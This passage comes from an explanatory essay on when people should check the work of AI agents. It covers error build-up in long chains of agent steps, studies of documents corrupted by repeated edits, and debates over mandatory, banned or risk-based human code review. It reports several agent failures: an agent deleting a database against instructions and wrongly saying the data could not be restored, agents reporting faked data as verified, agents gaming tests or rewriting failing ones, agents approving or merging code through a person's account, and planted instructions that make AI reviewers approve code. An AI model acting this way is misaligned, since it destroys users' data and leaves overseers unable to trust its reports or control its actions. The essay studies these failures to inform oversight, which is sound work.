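However, faster completion doesn't show that people missed fewer faults. Zhou and colleagues' method treats every step before a successful confirmation as correct. A mistaken confirmation would therefore be especially harmful, because the person would later search only the steps after it. In the small study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it was debatable whether the agent had made a mistake. In the other three, from the cooking game, people saw that the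 result was wrong but couldn't find where the error began.

The researchers planted a mistake in six of each participant's seven trials. They placed the checkpoints on the assumption that agents get 87.5% to 93% of steps right, which was realistic at the time. Such agents would finish only about a third of these tasks without a mistake. Current agents are much more reliable on tasks this short, so the method would place fewer checkpoints for them.

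Factory engineers faced a similar problem when they decided where to inspect goods on a production line. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) shows how to calculate the best locations when inspectors make mistakes, and finds that the usual simple rule for when to inspect doesn't always hold. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production Systems* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) finds that inspectors' average error rates can significantly change the best number and positions of inspection points, but that unpredictable variation in an inspector's performance makes little difference. To place its gates this way, a software team would first have to measure its reviewers' detection rates.

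### Mistaken rejections, linked errors and early harm

The ten-step calculation assumes that people never reject sound work. If they reject 10% of it while still catching 80% of faults, the faulty share of accepted work rises slightly, from 11.8% to 13.0% with a final check and from 9.9% to 11.0% with a check after every step. The share rises because the AI redoes the sound work that people reject, and may produce a faulty result that they accept. Mistaken rejections also waste time.

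The calculation also treats errors as independent, but Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models become more likely to make mistakes when their earlier mistakes are in view. If the 95% applies to steps that follow correct work, the chain's chance of success is still 59.9%, because a run fails at its first mistake, before that mistake can affect later steps. Failed runs would contain more mistakes, though. That could make them easier to recognise at the end, and it would make catching the first mistake early more useful for a person who checks every step.

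Finally, the calculation assumes that faulty work does harm only after someone accepts it. If an agent deletes a live customer database at step four, rejecting the result at the end won't restore the data, and another attempt may run the same command. A final check can't prevent harm of this kind, so even a gate that stops only 13.6% of dangerous commands before they run is better.

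## Errors and incidents in long chains of AI steps

A chain of AI steps saves time because nobody checks the work in between. In an early experiment with language models, however, a person could intervene after each step.

### Editing between the steps

In 2021, language models often did badly at tasks with several parts. Wu, Terry and Cai (2021), in *AI Chains*, split such tasks into steps and built an interface that showed each step's output. They called any such sequence of steps a chain, even though the user could check all of it. To turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly review, the model listed the problems, suggested improvements for each, and then wrote the paragraph. The user could edit or delete a suggestion before the model wrote the paragraph.

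Twenty employees of a large software company worked either on this task or on French flashcards for a trip to Paris. Each did their task twice with the same model, once in steps and once in a single text box. Two raters who did not know which interface had produced each result preferred the work done in steps 85% and 80% of the time.

With the text box, people reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time, compared with 36% when they worked in steps. In the step-by-step version, 77% of their edits refined the model's text, compared with 41% with the text box, where they more often threw the output away. Some people making flashcards deleted irrelevant topics, such as education, before the model could write sentences about them.

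The experiment can't show how much these edits helped, because splitting a task may improve a model's work even if nobody checks it. A third condition with the same steps but no editing would have separated the two effects. Although three steps are easy to follow, four participants found it hard to see how changing one step would affect the result, and a coding agent may take a hundred steps.

### How errors build up

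Sinha and colleagues found in an experiment with simple sums that a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. They then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Next, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the less accurate the model was on the hundredth turn. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop in accuracy was not caused by old errors carrying over into the total.

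Larger models coped better with long, correct conversations, but wrong answers earlier in a conversation still affected them. Models that reason before answering were not affected; reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Today's leading models also reason before answering, so this effect may matter less than it did.

Reasoning also allowed models to do much longer tasks. In a single answer, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. Small improvements per step make a large difference here. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the number of steps at which its chance of a flawless run falls to one half is

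$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

Errors cluster in realistic work. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on coding, computer and science tasks, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In coding, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

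This is compatible with the result for reasoning models. A model can add the next number correctly whatever the total is, but an agent that has misunderstood a bug will keep editing the wrong file, and each edit may count as another error. Some tasks are also hard throughout, so errors would cluster in those runs even if no mistake caused another. The eleven- to fourteen-fold increase therefore does not measure how much harm one mistake does.

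Agents that made a mistake still solved the task in 30.5% of cases. The rate was 72% in coding but only 19% in computer tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a coding agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong. Without a visible error, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Automatic tests can therefore replace some of the checks a person would make between steps, but only for faults the tests cover.

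### Documents after twenty edits

Much office work has no such tests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured what happens when a model edits a document repeatedly and nobody checks it. The researchers paired each edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure damage without writing out the correct result of every edit.

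Each of 19 models went through ten such pairs of edits, 20 edits in all, on documents from 52 fields. The table gives the average similarity to the original, from 0 to 100. A severe loss is a drop of at least 10 points in one pair of edits.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a severe loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
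| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost 25 points on average. The score weights the parts of a document by importance (in a recipe, the ingredients count for 40%), so a 25-point loss doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

Severe losses accounted for about 80% of the damage. A document could survive several edits almost intact and then lose much of its content in the next, so a user who had checked the first few results would have had little warning.

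The damage slowed after the first pair of edits. If GPT-5.4 had kept losing the same proportion with each pair, it would have ended at about 56 instead of 71.5. Perhaps the content that survived the early edits was easier to preserve. Each edit was also in a new session, so the model received the damaged document but no record of its mistakes. The losses continued, though, and GPT-5.4 was below 60 after 100 edits.

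The main exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly. Giving four models basic tools for editing files and running code lowered their final scores by about 6 points on average.

Microsoft, the researchers' employer, later published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the experiment as a stress test with little human checking and points out that commercial systems can add verification between steps. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair, since many users would notice a ruined ledger and stop long before the twentieth edit. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are only 16 months apart, so the newest models probably do less damage than those in the table.

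### Faults that the final output does not show

The person at the end of a chain may be unable to see a fault that entered near the beginning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven.

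In one run, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The user would have seen only the list of gyms reported as verified. In 25 of 58 runs of another system, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the program running the agents then printed a final answer that none of them had produced. Someone reading the answer would not know that the agent had been stopped.

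Claude annotated the runs, and no person checked its annotations, so the figures on where faults began are provisional. The crash count is more reliable because it came from a text search. All the runs had failed, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often chains fail.

Finished files can also contain faults that are hard to see. *DocOps* (2026), a test of agents that edit office documents, found that the agents often made plausible local changes while damaging parts of the file such as formulas or hidden sheets. If an agent replaces a formula with its current result, the spreadsheet looks the same until someone changes a number the formula used.

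Reviewers can't reliably judge the earlier steps of a run by its last step. In 84% of the failed coding and computer runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the final step contained no mistake. A reviewer who ran the program might find that it didn't work, but one who read only the agent's closing message probably wouldn't.

Reviewers could spot some early faults in a plan. The first mistake was an error of reasoning or planning in 46% of the runs that went wrong, and Claude Code users already reject plans far more often than single actions. But in Wang and colleagues' study, Claude judged that human review could have caught the fault in only 31 of the 95 runs, compared with 70 for an independent AI judge that read the unused evidence. These are estimates, because nobody reran the tasks with either kind of review.

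### Outputs too large to read

A longer document takes longer to check and may contain more damage. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 60 on documents of about 10,000.

Sampling is a weak check because the damage tends to be concentrated in a few places. If only one page of a 50-page report is damaged, someone who reads 10 pages has a one-in-five chance of seeing it. A diff helps if the agent has changed a few lines. But if the agent has split a ledger into twelve files, the diff may mark every line as changed, and the reviewer still has to read everything.

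Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. VentureBeat describes alterations as much harder for a person to detect. That seems right, since a missing list of ingredients is obvious, but 800 grams of butter instead of 200 looks like any other line in a recipe. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it did not measure how often people would notice the damage.

A reviewer can read the agent's log instead of its output. In Rahman and colleagues' study, two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run and agreed well on where it was (0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). People can therefore locate faults given the whole log and enough time, but some runs had 200 steps.

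Asking another model to find the mistake was much less reliable. The best of six leading models identified the exact step in 27% of failed coding runs and 32% of failed computer runs, and accuracy fell on longer runs. A small model that the researchers trained for this purpose did better. When it chose among several attempts at each task, the success rate on one set of computer tasks rose from 82% to 90%. Such a model might also help a human reviewer by pointing to the part of the log worth reading, although the researchers did not test this.

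### Harm done before the final check

If an agent does harm along the way but delivers a good result, the person who checks that result may have no reason to reject it. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment. The agent then finished the project, and the benchmark counted the task as solved.

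A keyword search followed by AI judges found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. None of the actions was necessary for the task, and three quarters were irreversible. The judges often disagreed about what was unsafe, so the count is approximate. A simpler search for suspicious commands missed 77% of these actions, which suggests that a short list of forbidden commands would not stop most of them.

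The harm can also be small and strange. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Someone reviewing only the end result would easily notice that the code was missing but could miss the renamed account.

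### Incidents in which a person could have refused

News reports can show how damage occurred even though a person could have refused the AI's action, but not how often this happens. Three incidents could come from ten thousand agent sessions or ten million, and nobody publishes the total. Reporters rarely hear about the commands that people stopped, and a deletion by an AI agent attracts more attention than the same deletion by a tired engineer. The companies involved also have an interest in how the cause is described.

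In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing it, deleted a database of business contacts. The database belonged to a web app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. An article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, the agent acknowledged afterwards that it had changed the database without permission and against instructions. It also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it.

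Lemkin's right to approve changes existed only as an instruction to the agent. The software had no permission prompt to make the delete command wait for his answer. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, because its claim about restoring the data was wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reports that he promised a refund and an investigation. The company began separating development databases from those used by live apps, and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is the stronger protection because it works even if the agent ignores an instruction and the user isn't watching.

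TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarizes a Financial Times report of a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. One of the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, resolve an issue "without intervention". Amazon says the cause was a person's mistake in setting access rights, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It adds that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries.

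In a statement in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, Amazon says that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports that Kiro inherited those permissions, which let it act without the usual approval from several people. User error and AI error can both explain the incident, since the access rights made the damage possible and the agent took the action that caused it.

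The third case involves advice rather than an agent's own actions. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app were down for nearly six hours after a software code error, according to Techzine. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had linked a series of incidents to changes made with AI. According to Fortune (2026), someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting Amazon had prepared the briefing for.

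Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. This evidence therefore doesn't justify blaming AI for the six-hour outage. The incident Amazon acknowledges was still a failure of human review, because the engineer was free to reject the advice. It isn't clear from the public account whether the engineer could see which wiki page the advice came from or how old the page was.

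The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says the claim that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools is "false". Such a rule might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes, because a senior engineer reviewing the code would not necessarily see the outdated page behind the change.

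## Arguments over which outputs a person must approve

Many firms are deciding whether to require the kind of approval that Amazon denies introducing. Some engineers want to drop human approval for routine changes, while some security guidelines require it for every change. Many teams base the requirement on how much damage a fault could do.

### The case for ending mandatory review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. It lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its code is changing. Monperrus claims that agents can do all of this more cheaply, and that they can read the whole project and its history, fix and test what they find, and write explanations for people who need to learn the code.

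The second step of the argument is about teams in which agents write the code and people must approve it. Errors in plausible-looking code are hard to see in a diff, and the review queue grows as agents produce more. People then approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass, so their approval only appears to provide assurance.

Finally, Monperrus concludes that mandatory human review of routine changes is already not worth the time and delay. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day. As agents improve, fewer faults remain that only a person would catch. Monperrus would keep mandatory review for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible.

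The essay presents no new data, and its support for these steps is uneven. Much of its evidence that agents are capable comes from SWE-bench, a test in which they fix reported problems in real projects. Finding an unreported fault in someone else's change is a different task, though a model that is good at one is probably fairly good at the other. The essay also never explains how agents would keep a team aware of its code. It discusses security instead, and later acknowledges that teams could lose informal conversations in which they share knowledge.

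Monperrus cites a 2015 paper to support the claim that people rubber-stamp agents' code, but that paper predates coding agents. In Chen and Stratton's records, reviewers commented more and asked for more revisions after agents arrived, which suggests the opposite. But careful reviewers can still miss faults, and in Anthropic's experiment testers stopped very few of the commands that the classifier had missed.

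Monperrus wants agents to pass a change to a person when their confidence is low or the risk is high, but acknowledges that a model may approve a faulty change without flagging it. If the change also looks routine, no person will review it. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree on a change.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes a trial that shows both the promise and the difficulty of this remedy. An engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 real pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one tool, so several tools together find much more than one does. But they also flagged about four places per pull request. If any tool could block a change, many changes would stop until someone decided which objections mattered.

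Researchers could test Monperrus's position by planting faults in routine changes, letting agents review them, and then giving people their usual amount of time to review whatever the agents approved. If people caught a substantial share of the remaining serious faults, human review would still be adding assurance. If they caught almost none, its defenders would have to justify it by its other purposes.

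### Firms that forbid people to review code

A three-person AI team at StrongDM, which sells software for managing access to company systems, has a stricter rule: "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team also bars people from writing the code.

The team first relied on ordinary tests, but agents took shortcuts such as writing `return true`, which passes a narrow test but does nothing useful. It now uses scenarios, which describe how a customer would use the product from start to finish. The team often stores them outside the codebase so that agents can't tailor the code to them. A model then estimates what share of the runs would satisfy the user. Agents also built working imitations of services such as Slack and Jira, which lets the team run thousands of scenarios an hour without using the real services.

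This moves human judgement from the code to the scenarios. In the discount example, a scenario in which a customer uses a loyalty code with no expiry date would expose the fault without anyone reading the source code, but somebody has to think of it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) adds that the model judging the results may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code.

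Cost is another obstacle. McCarthy says that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI has room for improvement. Willison (2026) had visited the team and admired its imitation services, but in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* he puts this spending at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price. McCarthy gives no figures on faults that reached customers. If outside experts read a sample of the code and found serious security holes that the scenarios had missed, that would refute the claim that scenarios can replace review.

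Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* defends the same approach for replacing old software, if a firm knows what it wants and how to prove it got it. This may be easier for a replacement than for a new product, because people can compare the new system's results with the old system's.

### Rules that require a person's approval

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, takes the opposite view. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells teams to require a developer's explicit approval before merging any AI-generated code. The approval is supposed to mean the developer has reviewed and understood the change. An AI review is not a substitute, and the developer who approves the code is accountable for it.

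Some open-source projects make the person who submits code responsible for reviewing any AI output in it. Debian, a volunteer project that makes an operating system, voted on eight proposals in August 2026. Under the winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors may use AI but are expected to understand, review and test its output. A proposed ban on AI contributions lost to "none of the above" by 257 votes to 144. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to review it.

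Making the submitter responsible doesn't guarantee that a second person will review the code. In Agarwal and colleagues' GitHub data, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent.

Security is one reason to require human approval. OWASP warns that agents often edit files unrelated to the request, and may delete a failing test or weaken it until it passes. A person reviewing the discount change might ask why it also edits the deployment settings. Attackers can also hide instructions in code to make an AI reviewer approve it, and Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defence against this.

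Accountability is another reason to require a person's approval. GitHub treats the pull request as a record of who was willing to take responsibility for a change, and Osmani notes that a model can't be on call when the software breaks.

People also learn how their software works by reviewing it. Agarwal and colleagues' theory predicts that a team that automates review will lose shared ownership of its code and pass on less knowledge. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. Few people ever understood all of a large codebase, but the danger is that nobody may understand a particular part when it breaks.

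Under the rule, approval is supposed to show that the reviewer understood the change, but a log shows only that someone clicked the button. In its own guidance, OWASP describes reviewers missing unrelated edits as the most common failure in reviewing agents' code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, half the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand.

Sometimes an approval record can't even confirm that a person clicked. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarizes a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead at the startup Bashi AI. Of 263 merges that needed a second person's approval, 71 rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals as Manji's own, and he had kept no record of which ones he had decided himself.

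Giving agents separate accounts with limited permissions would prevent this. *付録 C*, a Japanese translation of an appendix to OWASP's AI security standard, tells organisations to verify that agents cannot approve or merge their own work. A written instruction is weaker than a permission limit. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) describes an agent that merged a change even though the project's files contained a rule against it. Grazier then removed the merge permission on the server, and no agent has merged a change since.

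A firm could test the rule by removing human approval from a random half of its routine changes and keeping every other check. If faults, outages and repair times were the same in both halves after a year, the security and understanding arguments would fail for those changes. The accountability argument would still apply, but a named owner for each change might satisfy it without reading every diff.

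### Approval that depends on risk

Osmani would base the amount of review on what breaks if the code is wrong, how long the code will live, and how many people need to understand it. Someone building a prototype with no users can rely mostly on tests. A change to a payment system needs tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check, and approval from a person responsible for that system. Reversibility also matters, because undoing a mistake quickly limits the harm it can do.

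Large firms already use such schemes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system in which a model decides whether a change can go ahead without human review. The model's confidence must be at least 8 out of 10 across everything in the change.

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team uses automated checks and AI reviews, and requires human approval depending on risk. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, co-written with Osmani, says the aim is to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes that someone has to undo). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this approach. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that the company launched a trial version of its own pull request reviewers in November.

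Incidents and reverts, like bug reports, are slow to show some kinds of harm. For example, a team may not realise it has stopped understanding its code until it needs to make a difficult repair.

Risk-based schemes also try to make the remaining human checks easier, for example by having a person approve a plan before the agent starts. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a solo developer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans, lets agents work on them for hours, and uses an automated gate before merging. This suits someone with no colleagues who need to understand the code, but Osmani advises large teams against copying it.

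Small changes are easier to read, though splitting work into ten small diffs can hide their combined effect. Programmers can also write the tests first. The shop's programmer could write tests to check that a code works on its expiry date and that a code without a date never expires. If the agent then misread the terms, a test would fail, as long as the agent couldn't edit the tests. Osmani advises reviewers to read changed tests before the rest of the code, because agents sometimes rewrite a test to match faulty behavior.

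An AI review can also come before the human one. In GitHub's interviews, developers who ran a Copilot review before submitting their code cut the back-and-forth with reviewers by roughly a third. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, reviewers who started from an AI's comments searched less of the code themselves, which suggests showing the AI's comments only to the code's author.

In *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, argues that reviewers can't tell which parts of the code need care because a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence. It wants tools to help reviewers match their effort to the risk of each part, which it calls trust calibration.

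Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, developed the design in workshops with 17 practitioners. A reviewer starts with an overview of the change and an explanation of the agent's choices. Next, the tool rates the risk of each file and shows an AI judge's concerns as red, yellow or green lights. Finally, the reviewer reads the code in chunks, the smallest groups of edits that can work on their own.

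The proposed risk rating treats files and lines that rarely change as riskier. In the online shop, a discount function that someone edits every week would seem low-risk even though it handles money, so a team would also need to judge for itself how serious a mistake would be.

The researchers showed a video of the design to 43 professionals, and 63% expected it to reduce their reviewing effort. But about a third of them had taken part in the earlier workshops, and nobody used the tool on real work. The study is evidence that developers like the idea, but it did not measure whether they would catch more faults with it.

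### Five changes sorted by risk

Suppose the shop's programmer has five changes ready on a Monday morning. The programmer could sort them as follows.

| Change | Possible harm | Can the shop undo it? | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | A few confused readers | Yes, in minutes | Automated checks and an AI review |
| Refuse expired discount codes | Lost sales and wrong refunds | The code, yes; the refunds, only partly | A person approves the plan and tests, and a colleague who knows the shop's terms reads the diff |
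| Change how customers log in | Strangers get into accounts | The code, yes; leaked data, no | Two different AI reviewers, then a security engineer reads every line |
| Email all customers about the new rule | Thousands of people get a false promise | No | A person checks the text and the recipient list, then sends it |
| Delete expired codes from the live database | Loyalty codes without dates disappear | Only from a backup | The programmer makes a backup, inspects the list of codes to be deleted, and approves the command |

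The size of a change is a poor guide to whether a person should have to approve it, since a delete command may be one line long and a spelling correction might affect twenty pages. The programmer can also make a change less risky before reviewing it, for example by marking old codes as inactive instead of deleting them.

Changes can be sorted into the wrong review category. For example, a change described as a spelling correction belongs in a stricter category if it also edits the deployment settings. A sorting tool should therefore check which files changed rather than rely on the agent's description.

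Whether sorting catches more than reviewing everything depends on both the sorting and the reviewers. Let $s$ be the share of dangerous changes that reach a person, $d_r$ the detection rate when people review only the changes sent to them, and $d_a$ the rate when they review everything. If the automated checks are the same in both cases, people catch more with sorting when

$$s\,d_r > d_a.$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are dangerous, and people who review all 1,000 catch four of them. If a sorting tool sends people only 100 changes, including eight of the dangerous ones, and they catch 80% of those eight, they stop about six. But if the lighter load raises their detection rate only from 40% to 45%, they stop fewer than four, which is worse than reviewing everything. Evidence that sorting tools miss many dangerous changes, or that reviewers' detection rates improve little when they have fewer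 changes to review, would count against risk-based approval.

A firm can check for serious faults in changes that skipped human approval by having people review a random sample of them. If reviewers examine 300 and find no serious faults, probably fewer than 1% of such changes have a serious fault that reviewers would recognise. That could still mean up to 100 seriously faulty changes in 10,000, or up to 200 if reviewers recognise only half of the serious faults.

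### Responsibility and blame

None of these schemes settles who is responsible for a fault. Stanford Law School asks who would be liable if code that nobody had read failed: the engineers who designed the system, the AI provider, or the company that sold the product. Naming an approver for every change may determine who gets blamed without resolving that question.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In Elish's comparison, the blamed person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

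A programmer who knows the shop's terms, has time to read the diff and approves `<=` without looking is responsible for the result. A reviewer who reads the same pull request carefully but can't see that the agent altered the customer database overnight is not responsible for that damage, even though their name is in the log as the approver. Other cases are mixed. A clerk who must send twenty replies an hour could have checked a particular refund promise, but the manager who set that target made it impossible to check every reply.

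OWASP's rule makes no exception for faults that the approver could not realistically have caught. Debian's rule is easier to defend, because a volunteer who doesn't understand a change can usually wait or not submit it, while an employee with a deadline may not have that choice.

Monperrus would keep human approval where the law requires a named person, but also argues that people are poorly placed to catch errors in agents' code. If that is true of regulated code too, the named person is there mainly to take the blame. Approvers with fewer changes to review could spend longer on each one, but they would also need the knowledge and information to find the errors.

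Holding people accountable can still make them more careful. One programmer quoted by Agarwal and colleagues says review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse. But accountability can help only with faults that a careful person could find. Firms may also want a named approver for their own protection. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), practitioners expect human oversight to remain central for accountability, organisational risk and understanding.

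Tech Brew (2026) reports that Amazon blamed people rather than AI for the interruption to an AWS service. Amazon may be right, but if the engineer using Kiro didn't know about the unusually broad permissions, much of the responsibility lies with whoever granted them.

A firm can test in advance whether its approvers could realistically prevent the failures it would hold them responsible for. It can plant such faults in ordinary work and give reviewers their usual time and information. If even careful reviewers miss nearly all of the faults, the firm needs a different check, and the people who decided to rely on the original one should be held responsible for the failures it misses.
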